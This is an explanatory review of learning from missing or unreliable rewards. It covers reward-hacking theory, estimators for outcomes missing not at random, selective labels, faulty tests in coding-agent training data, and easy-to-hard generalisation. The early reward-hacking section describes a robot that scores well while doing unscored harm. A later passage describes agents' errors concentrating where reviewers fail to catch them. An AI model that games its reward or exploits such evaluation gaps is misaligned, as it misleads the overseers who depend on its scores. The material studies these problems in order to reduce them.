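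If the designer wants one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a suitable reward function always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs it by giving +1 for the action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But this helps little when feedback is missing, because the designer must already know the right action in every state, and the scores in one state need not be related to those in another. If a state has no scores, the scores from other states would not determine the robot's action there.

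### Optimising a reward with parts left out

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that when some chores go unscored, there is rarely a mathematical guarantee that a robot that does well on the scored ones will do no harm elsewhere. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy increases the expected return under one and decreases it under the other.

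In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 despite being worth 2. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, and the robot can't partly clean a room, a higher score never means less value to the owner. Leaving out the kitchen is safe here because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

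This safety disappears when the robot may choose at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a lower scored return than one that always cleans only the attic (0.9 rather than 1), but a higher true return (1.9 rather than 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that when a robot may use any fixed probabilities for its actions in each state, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

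A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift these weights in every direction that the environment allows. Unless two reward functions rank policies alike, or one gives them all the same return, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because small shifts remain possible. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there are pairs of reward functions that rank policies differently, and each give some policies different returns, but are still unhackable, meaning that no switch between policies raises one return and lowers the other. Such pairs exist as long as the policies don't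 all have the same weights.

The theorem applies directly to a learner that counts missing rewards as zero, because such a learner optimises a reward function that leaves out the unscored parts. It also applies to a reward model whose estimates rank policies differently from the true rewards. But it doesn't measure the damage. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice, and their definition counts even tiny conflicts between policies that training might never produce. In the three-room house, a robot with the highest score for the attic and bedroom might skip the kitchen, which still gives the owner 2 out of 3. If entering the unscored kitchen means breaking an heirloom, with a true reward of −10, a robot that goes in can get the same top score while the true total is −8.

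### What an absent evaluator would have given

Kazemipour and colleagues treat an unseen reward as the score a supervisor would have given if present. This works well for a spill in an empty house, because the owner can recognise a puddle, dislikes puddles at any hour, and has probably scored others like it.

The explanation works less well for a job such as descaling the boiler, which the owner may be unable to judge even from beside the robot. If the owner gives no score, the feedback is still missing even though the owner was present. If the owner gives +1 because the robot looked busy, the score rewards looking busy. Requiring a truthful monitor rules out that false score, but only by assuming a true reward that differs from the owner's verdict, and what makes that reward true then needs a separate explanation.

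The best reply is to change the hypothetical evaluator to an owner who knows the relevant facts, for example because a heating engineer has opened the boiler. The true reward is then the score that this owner would give. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows for something similar in its treatment of "objective goals", where the preferences belong to a designer and cover the designer's experiences instead of the agent's. On this view, the evaluator measures something that exists independently of the score, since limescale harms the boiler whether or not the owner can detect it.

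This reply works when the owner's interest depends on a fact, but it is less convincing when better information could change the owner's judgement in different ways. Suppose the robot rearranges the living room. The owner might dislike the result at first, enjoy it after a month, and dislike it again after talking to a decorator. Each later judgement rests on more information, but it isn't obvious which one should define the reward. The owner may also never form a preference, in which case the completeness axiom fails and there may be no reward to recover.

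The designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts and what that person should know, because the robot cannot infer this from scores that nobody gave. For the boiler, the designer could define the reward as the score an engineer would give after an inspection. Paying an engineer to inspect a few boilers would then supply some of the missing rewards, but asking the owner to watch more often would not.

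## When can missing rewards be recovered from the data?

A learner can recover the average of a set of missing rewards if it knows enough about why they are missing. It can learn this from the data when the observed variables explain which rewards are missing. When the gaps depend on the unseen rewards themselves, the learner needs another source of information, and several recent methods rely on events that can still be observed after a reward is lost.

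### Imputation and weighting

The coding agent's rewrites work half the time, and the test server logs successes more often than failures. Suppose first an easier case, in which rewards are missing at random, so that the chance of a result being logged depends on the size of the project but not on the result itself. Of 100 rewrites, 50 are in small projects, where 80 per cent work, and 50 are in large projects, where 20 per cent work. The server logs 80 per cent of the results from small projects and 20 per cent of those from large ones. The log then holds 34 successes and 16 failures, so the estimated success rate is 68 per cent.

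Imputation fills each gap with a prediction. Logged results average 0.8 in small projects and 0.2 in large ones, so the learner gives each missing result the average for its project size, and the average over all 100 rewrites is 0.5. Inverse-probability weighting uses only the logged results, but counts each one more than once to represent similar results that the server lost. A result with a recording probability of 0.8 counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and one with a probability of 0.2 counts five times. The 32 logged successes from small projects and the 2 from large ones then count as 40 + 10 = 50 successes in 100 attempts.

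Mahrooghi and colleagues also describe a doubly robust estimator, which combines the two. It starts with a prediction for every case and adds the weighted prediction errors from the logged cases. The estimate is correct in the long run if either the predictions or the recording probabilities are correct. For example, a learner might ignore project size and predict 0.68 for every rewrite, but use the correct recording probabilities. Its weighted errors average −0.18, which brings the estimate down to 0.5. When the visible facts fall into a few categories and the learner uses simple averages, all three estimators agree. The choice of estimator matters when the learner has to fit a model.

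Weighted estimates become erratic when some recording probabilities are small, because a few results then get very large weights. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, simulated a website that shows ranked lists and records fewer responses to items further down. Weighting by the true recording probabilities removed the bias, but the estimates varied widely between data sets. Weighting by a crude average probability for each position did better overall. Where position mattered most, its mean squared error was about 88 per cent lower than that of an estimator that in effect counted missing responses as zero. Despite the paper's title, recording in this simulation depends only on the user's context and the position, so the rewards are missing at random in the sense used here.

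Weighting also extends to tasks where actions change the state. *A Framework of Decision-relevant observability* (Bleile, 2025) gives a version of Q-learning that divides each recorded reward by its recording probability and counts each missing one as zero, so the scaling makes up for the zeros on average. The convergence proof requires every recording probability to be above some positive minimum and not depend on the reward.

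In practice, the first assumption to fail for all these methods is that rewards are missing at random. If the log leaves out project size, the learner cannot correct for it, and no one can tell from the log that a correction was needed.

### What the log alone can establish

The original server logs 80 per cent of successful rewrites and 20 per cent of failed ones. Weighting each logged result by the inverse of its logging probability still recovers the correct success rate. The 40 logged successes count 1.25 times each and the 10 logged failures count five times each, which gives 50 of each and a rate of 0.5.

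A tester would rarely know the recording probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Calculating the one for successes requires dividing the logged successes by all successes, and the log doesn't show how many successes were lost. If all 50 lost rewrites had worked, the probabilities would be 40/90 for successes and 10/10 for failures. If none had worked, they would be 40/40 and 10/60. These splits and every one in between fit the log equally well, so the tester needs outside evidence, such as a random audit of the lost rewrites.

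Without such evidence, the tester can calculate worst-case bounds by assuming first that every missing outcome was a failure, then that every one was a success. The rewrite's success rate lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and the fix's between 0.3 and 0.8. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) derive the general formula in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* and credit it to the economist Charles Manski. The width of the interval is the range of possible rewards multiplied by the share of rewards that are missing. Further attempts don't narrow the interval, and no valid method can narrow it without more assumptions.

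The tester can't use these bounds to choose between the options, because both rates could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. With 100 attempts at each option, the bounds would show that the fix is better only if the server lost fewer than 10 successful fixes and failed rewrites combined. It loses 30 successful fixes and 40 failed rewrites.

The tester could narrow the bounds by limiting how selective the server can be. Suppose the tester knows that the server logs fixes regardless of the result, and assumes that it is at most twice as likely to log one outcome of a rewrite as the other. The logged odds of success for a rewrite are 4 to 1, so the true odds would lie between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, and the success rate between 0.67 and 0.89. The tester would confidently choose the rewrite, but would be wrong because the server is actually four times as likely to log a rewrite's success as its failure.

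A cautious limit on hidden selection can leave few firm conclusions. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) analysed the records of a German bank that observed repayment only for the loan applicants it had accepted. Among existing customers, nine coefficients in the bank's repayment model were statistically significant. Bücker then allowed good applicants to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad ones with the same recorded details. Only one coefficient still had a clear sign at the 95 per cent level. Three of the others had already lost their clear sign when Bücker extended the estimate to rejected applicants, before allowing for any hidden selection.

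### Evidence from what happens next

A shadow variable can give a single answer instead of an interval. The learner always observes this variable, which carries information about the reward but is unrelated to whether the reward is recorded once the reward itself is accounted for. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) shows that a yes-or-no shadow variable can be enough to identify the distribution of a yes-or-no outcome.

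For the coding agent, such a variable might be whether users report a bug in the following month. Suppose no report follows 80 per cent of successful rewrites and 30 per cent of failed ones, whether or not the server logged the result. These are the expected counts:

| | No bug report | Bug report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged successes | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Logged failures | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Missing outcomes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
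| All rewrites | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Predicting the missing rewards from the reports still gives a success rate that is far too high, because successes are overrepresented in the logged cases whether or not a report arrives. Among logged rewrites, 32 of the 35 without a report and 8 of the 15 with one were successes. If the learner fills the gaps with these rates, it gets an overall success rate of 0.74.

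The logged cases do correctly show how often each outcome leads to a report. The learner can therefore look for two numbers, one for "no report" and one for "report", that average to 1 after a success and to 0 after a failure:

0.8 × b(no report) + 0.2 × b(report) = 1

0.3 × b(no report) + 0.7 × b(report) = 0

The solution, called a bridge function, is b(no report) = 1.4 and b(report) = −0.6. These values are useful only as part of an average, since no rewrite has a reward of 1.4 or −0.6. Averaged over all 100 rewrites, they give (55 × 1.4 − 45 × 0.6)/100 = 0.5, the true success rate. The learner can also keep the logged outcomes and use the bridge function only for the 50 missing ones. These add up to 20 × 1.4 − 30 × 0.6 = 10 successes, which with the 40 logged successes again makes 50.

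### The next state as a shadow variable

Wei and colleagues apply this idea to decisions made over several steps. Their aim is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a new policy would do from data that a different policy produced. As the shadow variable they use the next state, which the log of a Markov decision process already contains. The method has three steps:

1. Using only the steps with a recorded reward, learn a bridge function b(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state. For each state, action and reward *r*, its average over the possible next states must equal *r*.
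2. Keep the recorded rewards and fill each gap with the value of the bridge function.
3. Start at the last step and work backwards. At each step, add the reward to the estimated value of what follows under the new policy, and fit a model that predicts this total from the state and action. The average value at the start is the estimate for the policy.

The new policy may take into account whether the previous reward was recorded. A doctor, for instance, might choose a more conservative treatment when the last result is missing. The method does not estimate the recording probabilities, so it avoids the very large weights that small probabilities produce.

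One of the method's four assumptions, exclusion, is that once the state, action and reward are fixed, the next state is unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. Wei and colleagues argue that whether a clinic records a patient's outcome typically depends on the patient's present condition, not on later events. But a recorded result can change later events. For example, a failed rewrite that crashes the server may never reach users, so nobody reports a bug in it. If half of the unlogged failures had no report for this reason, instead of 30 per cent, the bridge method would estimate a success rate of 0.66 and again rank the rewrite above the fix. This estimate lies well within the worst-case bounds, so they would not reveal the error. Exclusion can also fail because an agent alters the later evidence.

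Relevance means that, among recorded cases, the next state helps predict the reward even when the current state and action are known. Positivity means that every possible reward has some chance of being recorded, in every state and after every action. If the server never logged a failed rewrite, the learner couldn't find out how often failures lead to bug reports. The formal assumption also rules out rewards that are always recorded, although these would do no harm. The paper's marketing example violates this last requirement, because cases without a purchase are always recorded.

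Completeness is a stronger form of relevance that requires the next state to be informative enough to distinguish all the possible rewards. A yes-or-no sign can do this for two outcomes but generally not for three. Suppose some rewrites partly work and have a reward of 0.5, and 40 per cent of them lead to no bug report. The bridge values of 1.4 and −0.6 would then give these rewrites an average of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and no other pair of values would be right for all three outcomes.

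Wei and colleagues use completeness to guarantee that a bridge function exists and is unique. Identifying the average reward requires only that one exists, because any function that satisfies the bridge condition gives the correct average. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) likewise shows that a shadow variable can identify an average under weaker conditions than identifying the full distribution requires.

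### Simulations and a hospital data set

Wei and colleagues first tested the bridge method in simulated tasks with two actions, where higher rewards were more likely to be recorded. They repeated each test with 50 random seeds and set the share of missing rewards at about 20, 40 or 80 per cent. In eight-step tasks with between 64 and 2,048 logged trajectories, the bridge method had the lowest mean squared error throughout, and its error kept falling as the data grew. The errors from dropping missing rewards and from weighting both levelled off above zero.

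Every method was less accurate on longer tasks, because errors at later steps feed into the estimates for earlier ones. With 512 trajectories, the bridge method's mean squared error stayed below about 1 for up to 16 steps. Imputation's error exceeded 100 million at 32 steps, even with only 20 per cent of rewards missing. The bridge method's advantage was smaller when the reward was a simple linear function of the states and action, and with 80 per cent of rewards missing, imputation did about as well. In both versions of the simulation, the reward depended directly on the next state, so the relevance assumption held by design.

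The second test used records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each record covered ten four-hour periods, and the reward was the improvement in the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, from one period to the next. All the rewards were known, so Wei and colleagues removed some artificially and made low rewards more likely to disappear. The numerical table in their appendix gives these estimates of the new policy's value:

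| Rewards removed | All rewards kept | Bridge function | Weighting | Gaps dropped | Imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The values in the column with all rewards kept vary between rows because the policy lowers doses after a missing reward, so removing more rewards changes the treatment it recommends. The bridge method is the most accurate in every row. With 80 per cent of rewards removed, its figure of 4.98 is more than twice the full-data figure of 2.32, although the main text describes it as close to the full-data estimate even under severe missingness.

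This error is more worrying because the test was easy. The patient's state includes the SOFA score, so anyone with two successive states can calculate the missing reward by subtraction. The artificial removal also satisfied exclusion by design. A perfect bridge function therefore existed, but the neural network trained on the recorded cases to find it learned a function that was far from it. A reward such as a patient's own rating of quality of life would be much harder to infer from the next state.

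### When the later evidence is weak

If the trace differs only slightly between successes and failures, small errors in the data can greatly change the estimate. In the coding example, if 52 per cent of successes and 48 per cent of failures had no bug report, all the assumptions would still hold, but the bridge values would be 13 and −12. An error of one percentage point in the share of rewrites without a report would then shift the estimated success rate by 25 percentage points, compared with 2 points under the original bridge values of 1.4 and −0.6.

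The same problem appears in the error bound that Wei and colleagues prove. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most proportional to the square of the number of steps times a measure of how hard it is to recover rewards from next states. The bound shrinks with more logged trajectories, but halving it takes four to sixteen times as many, depending on how smooth the functions to be learned are. The bound also assumes that the new policy's choices come to resemble the logged ones at later steps, so it provides little information about policies that keep departing from the logged choices.

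In the bridge method, the strong relevance assumption is likely to fail first when the reward is a person's judgement, because a judgement may not affect the next state. The exclusion assumption is more likely to fail first when the reward is an outcome that people act on as soon as they see it.

Bücker shows how little a weak shadow variable can contribute. The German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote used how many months applicants had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it hardly affected acceptance. But it also barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 where the usual standard is 10. The analysis had estimated that the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a good applicant than for a bad one with the same details. Bücker's recalculated 95 per cent range for that figure, which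 he does not claim is exact, runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

When the evidence is weak, Chen and colleagues drop the completeness assumption and report an interval. In their application, customers choose whether to rate a service, but the company keeps every conversation. A language model assesses the quality of the service in each conversation. The method then finds every set of recording probabilities that could explain the assessments of unrated conversations, and calculates the lowest and highest average rating they allow. In semi-synthetic tests based on real customer-service conversations, these intervals were about 89 per cent narrower than the worst-case bounds.

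The language model's assessments can be inaccurate or systematically too generous, as long as they are unrelated to whether the customer left a rating among customers with the same rating and other recorded facts. The data cannot test this exclusion assumption, and making the assessments more informative can make it less plausible. A prompt that includes the customer's history may predict the rating better, but the resulting assessment may also reflect how likely the customer is to leave one. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how much the interval widens as they allow larger departures from exclusion. This is more useful than a single estimate for a company that has reason to doubt the assumption.

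### Recovering the recording probabilities

Mahrooghi and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to find the recording probabilities themselves. Their learner faces a bandit problem and sees a mediator, a variable that the action influences and that in turn influences the outcome. An example is the time a reader spends on a recommended article. Any other informative auxiliary variable can take its place, so the bug reports will do here. Let *u* be the number of missing successes for each logged one, and *v* the number of missing failures for each logged one. The table of rewrites then gives two equations, for rewrites without and with a bug report:

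32u + 3v = 20

8u + 7v = 30

The solution is u = 0.25 and v = 4. There are 0.25 missing successes for every logged one, so the probability of recording a success is 1/1.25 = 0.8. There are four missing failures for every logged one, so the probability of recording a failure is 1/5 = 0.2. The tester could not get these probabilities from the log alone. Weighting each logged outcome by the inverse of its recording probability gives the correct success rate of 0.5.

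Mahrooghi and colleagues' learner re-estimates the probabilities as it goes and adds an exploration bonus to account for the remaining uncertainty. They prove that its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, as it would if every reward were visible. The regret is larger when recording probabilities are low or when the mediator barely distinguishes the outcomes. The learner adapted successfully in a simulation with ten options and five possible outcomes over 100,000 rounds, but at least half of every kind of outcome was recorded.

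The method assumes that, for a given action and outcome, whether the outcome is recorded does not depend on the mediator. It also requires completeness for every action. Completeness is likely to fail first, because with five outcomes the mediator must respond differently to each. If it responds almost identically to rewards of 3 and 4, the equations nearly coincide, and small counting errors produce large errors in the probabilities. The method also covers only outcomes with a limited number of values, and Mahrooghi and colleagues leave continuous outcomes for future work.

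### Trajectories that stop early

The next state can also be missing, as when a patient leaves hospital and the latest reward and everything after it go unrecorded. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) handle this case by estimating each patient's chance of remaining in the data and giving more weight to remaining patients who resemble those who left. The next state cannot serve as a shadow variable here, so the analyst has to choose another.

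In the simulations, higher rewards made trajectories more likely to stop. An estimate from the remaining data alone was too low by about 0.6, while the weighted estimates had almost no bias. The uncorrected estimate's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time with 500 trajectories but only 82 per cent with 1,000, because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

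Wang and colleagues then applied the method to sepsis patients, about 72 per cent of whom had incomplete records. They used the patient's previous score on a coma scale as the shadow variable and included the current score in the model of which patients leave. Weighting barely changed the results. For one policy, the estimate rose from 4.46 to 4.54, with a confidence interval about two units wide. Since nobody knows the true value, the small change could mean that early discharge caused little bias or that it caused more and weighting failed to correct it.

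Exclusion is the assumption most likely to fail here, because doctors deciding on a discharge can see the earlier coma score and may care whether the patient is improving. Bücker proves more generally that if a decision-maker selects cases using the best available prediction of the outcome, any feature that improves that prediction also affects the selection. Such a feature is relevant but cannot satisfy exclusion. This favours shadow variables that appear only after the decision about recording, such as the next state. The result has exceptions, for example when the decision-maker uses a prediction rule too simple to capture how a feature matters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that justifying a model of the missingness is difficult and often requires expert knowledge of the setting.

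### Good decisions from wrong values

A learner doesn't always need the correct rewards, since knowing which action is best may be enough. Bleile calls missing data relatively ignorable for an estimate if leaving them out doesn't change the estimate's expected value. In Bleile's example, a study compares two groups but loses the top fifth of the results in each. Both averages are too low, but if they are too low by the same amount, the difference between them is still correct.

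The coding agent would likewise still choose the fix if the server were equally selective about both options. But if the server logged 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures for each, the recorded success rates would be 0.86 and 0.8, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.06. The missing outcomes would then be ignorable for the choice but not for the size of the difference. Bleile's formal definition concerns the expected value of an estimate, while the accompanying explanation concerns the choice of action, and this example shows that missing outcomes can change the first without changing the second.

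Bleile tested the idea in a four-cell gridworld with a hidden setting. Q-learning reached an average return of 9.79 when the setting had no effect and 7.06 when it reversed the agent's movements. In this experiment, Bleile hid part of the state but left the rewards visible. Bleile's theorem for missing rewards, which uses the weighted version of Q-learning, assumes that the rewards are missing at random, so it gives no guarantee when they are missing not at random.

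In practice, the first assumption to fail is that selective recording distorts every option equally. The test server violates it because it records selectively only for rewrites. Over several steps, even an equal distortion can change the decision. Suppose one plan earns 0.5 in a single step and another earns 0.2 in each of two steps, for a total of 0.4. If selective recording makes every reward look 0.2 higher, the totals become 0.7 and 0.8, and the agent chooses the worse plan because that plan's total includes the error twice.

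## What happens when behaviour that is hard to judge goes unlabelled?

Evaluators mostly label what they can judge. The household robot's owner scores the floors every day but gives no score for the boiler, where the limescale is out of sight. A reward model trained on these scores may be very accurate on floors, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would score the boiler.

### Selective labels

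*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans and, like the German bank in Bücker's study, learned about repayment only from applicants it had accepted. The company could therefore check a model's decision to reject someone its loan officers had approved, but not a decision to approve someone they had rejected. The officers may also have relied on impressions they never wrote down. Rejected applicants could then be riskier than approved ones with identical files, which would make the repayment data missing not at random.

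Suppose people reviewing a coding agent's work label 60 of 100 patches and skip 40 that are too tangled to judge. A reward model scores 57 of the labelled patches correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent on those patches. Its accuracy over all 100 could be anywhere from 57 per cent, if it is wrong about all 40 skipped patches, to 97 per cent, if it is right about all of them.

Comparing two decision-makers is easier than measuring either one, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. D'Amour, explaining a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that the uncertainty comes from applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. For each of them, either the officers made a mistake or the model would. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the range of possible differences in error rates is twice as wide as the share of such applicants. If they make up 5 per cent of all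 applicants, the range is 10 percentage points wide. The records are therefore less informative about a model the more refusals it would overrule.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the cases of the most lenient judges, who leave the fewest outcomes unseen, and identifies which of the released defendants a model would have detained. A developer could likewise rely on the reviewers who are willing to judge the most patches, but this cannot help with patches that every reviewer skips.

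### How difficulty removes labels

Some tasks never get a label because developers choose training tasks that they can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that even automatic scoring needs a target for each new task, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. These targets are expensive to produce in expert fields, and an open-ended task may have several good answers, depending on the context. If developers exclude whole kinds of task, whether a reward is missing depends only on the kind of task, which the learner can see. The rewards are then missing at random, but positivity fails, as it did for the broken vase, so reweighting the labelled tasks cannot make up for the missing labels.

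When evaluators skip individual cases, which labels are missing can also depend on quality. If a reviewer skips every patch over 500 lines, the missing labels depend only on length. But a reviewer may skip whatever looks confusing, and faults can make a patch confusing. The labelled patches would then give too high a success rate, as the test server's log did for rewrites. They could also give too low a rate, since a crash is obvious at once while a working patch may take hours to confirm.

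Ties cause a similar problem when evaluators compare pairs of answers, because whether a pair ends in a tie depends on how close the two answers are in quality. Suppose developers compare two writing styles with the same reference answer, 100 times each. The cautious style wins 30 times, loses 10 times and ties 60 times. The bold style wins 65 times and loses 35 times. If the developers drop the ties, the cautious style wins 75 per cent of its comparisons and the bold style wins 65 per cent, so the cautious style looks better. If they count each tie as half a win, the cautious style scores only 60 per cent and the bold style looks better. If evaluators have only one button for both "equally good" and "I can't tell", the data will also mix ties with missing judgements.

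Developers may also remove annotators who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects judgements of harm in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way to train language models on people's ratings. In one data set, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The half who rated similar prompts less consistently gave scores 13.2 points lower on average. With the small numbers of ratings typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

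A lenient rating was thus less likely to pass the filter than a severe one. For a learner that sees only the remaining ratings, and not who gave them, the removed ratings are missing not at random. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes, but the main text reports them as the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would shift the average by only about 6.6 points. The result also does not show that filtering made the verdicts worse, because there is no true harm score to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

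Some of the discarded ratings may not have reflected a preference. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Dropping such scores loses little. But developers also filter out items on which annotators disagree, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that this excludes complex cases. Forcing an answer doesn't solve the problem, because annotators then record guesses in place of some of the missing judgements. Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers.

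### When unchecked work counts as a pass

Software tests can also turn a missing label into a wrong one. A patch that passes every test gets a reward of 1 for the whole job, even if no test runs the part of the program that it breaks. Developers can find part of this gap by measuring which code their tests run. But they write tests for the failures they expect, so whether a fault gets recorded depends on its type.

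Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured such errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks taken from public software projects. The agent reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, which earns a reward of 1 if it passes hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Two families of language models looked for errors in the tests, and the researchers counted an error only if running a program reproduced it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 per cent had a test that rejected correct fixes, for example because it required an exact message that the description never mentioned. The tasks that survived this audit went into training. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on those tasks, 26 per cent were wrong, and the auditors couldn't tell whether another 37 per cent were correct.

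Many tasks that looked too hard had faulty tests. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74 per cent of those that a small model failed in all eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one sentence to the task description raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight.

Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves. Zhang and colleagues found that using this filter to remove such errors has little effect on training. Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and updates the model only when the rewards differ. Tasks on which all eight attempts score zero therefore teach the model almost nothing, even if they are kept. The harm comes from faulty tests that some attempts pass, which supplied about a fifth of the comparisons that the model learned from, with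 or without the filter.

The researchers then trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that it solved on two benchmarks, averaged over three training runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
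| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

The audited tasks gave better results than the original ones, by 2.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Results from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original ones. The audit removed some tasks, replaced others and repaired a few, so the figures don't show which change helped most.

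The extra tests caught a quarter of the wrong patches that had passed, yet the scores hardly changed. The wrong patches may still have been harmful. Both benchmarks use tests that can also accept wrong patches, so a model that learned to write fewer of them might not score any higher.

A language model that stands in for an unavailable evaluator can make the same kind of error. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested this on simulated customer service. A judge with generic instructions passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts, many of which read fluently. Instructions developed from attempts with known outcomes reduced the rate to 11.5 per cent, but the difference was only three attempts.

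When a label is absent, the agent's behaviour depends on what it learned elsewhere, whereas a wrong label rewards the mistake. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on flawed human judgement concentrates an agent's errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Checking whether annotators agree will not reveal errors they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction, although they have not yet tested this.

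### From easy tasks to hard ones

If only easy tasks have labels, developers have to hope that what a model learns from them carries over to hard ones. Early results were encouraging. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models could generalise from easy problems to harder ones. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied a related idea, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, so the hard tasks have labels but some are wrong.

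Kordi and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, using the answers of thousands of language models. Their ranking method comes from educational testing and assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). They divided each benchmark into ten levels, trained a model on one level at a time and tested it on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, and it sometimes made the model worse. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test, training on the easiest level helped at nearby levels, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half.

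Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define difficulty. Earlier studies often used human measures, such as the school year in which pupils meet a question, but Kordi and colleagues found that these mostly had little relation to how hard questions are for models. Neither difficulty for people nor difficulty for models quite fits the problem of missing labels, which depends on how hard an answer is to judge. For example, a mathematical proof may be very hard to find yet easy to check by computer.

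The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain imitation, and GRPO did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the benefit was close to zero or negative. This is a concern because hard, unlabelled tasks may differ from the labelled ones in more than difficulty.

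Leaving out hard examples can reduce performance even when some skill carries over from easy ones. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that has to use prescribed technical terms. The system got 78.7 per cent of the terms right after training on easy examples alone, compared with 89.9 per cent after training on the same number of hard ones. A mixture in which only a quarter of the examples were hard achieved 71 per cent of that gain. Terminology is a narrow test, but the result suggests that even a few labels for hard cases can be valuable.

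A model may also learn the wrong lesson from easy labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to get truthful answers from a language model by using labels for easy tasks, no labels, or a combination. One easy task was to pick the larger of two numbers, and a harder one was to pick the correct solution to a maths problem. When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths.

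All these experiments used hard tasks with known answers, since otherwise nobody could have scored the results. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks beyond human ability would not have such answers. The test questions have therefore gone through the same selection as the training labels, because in each case someone could establish the answer. Such experiments can show whether skill carries over to tasks that are hard to solve, but not to tasks that nobody can grade.

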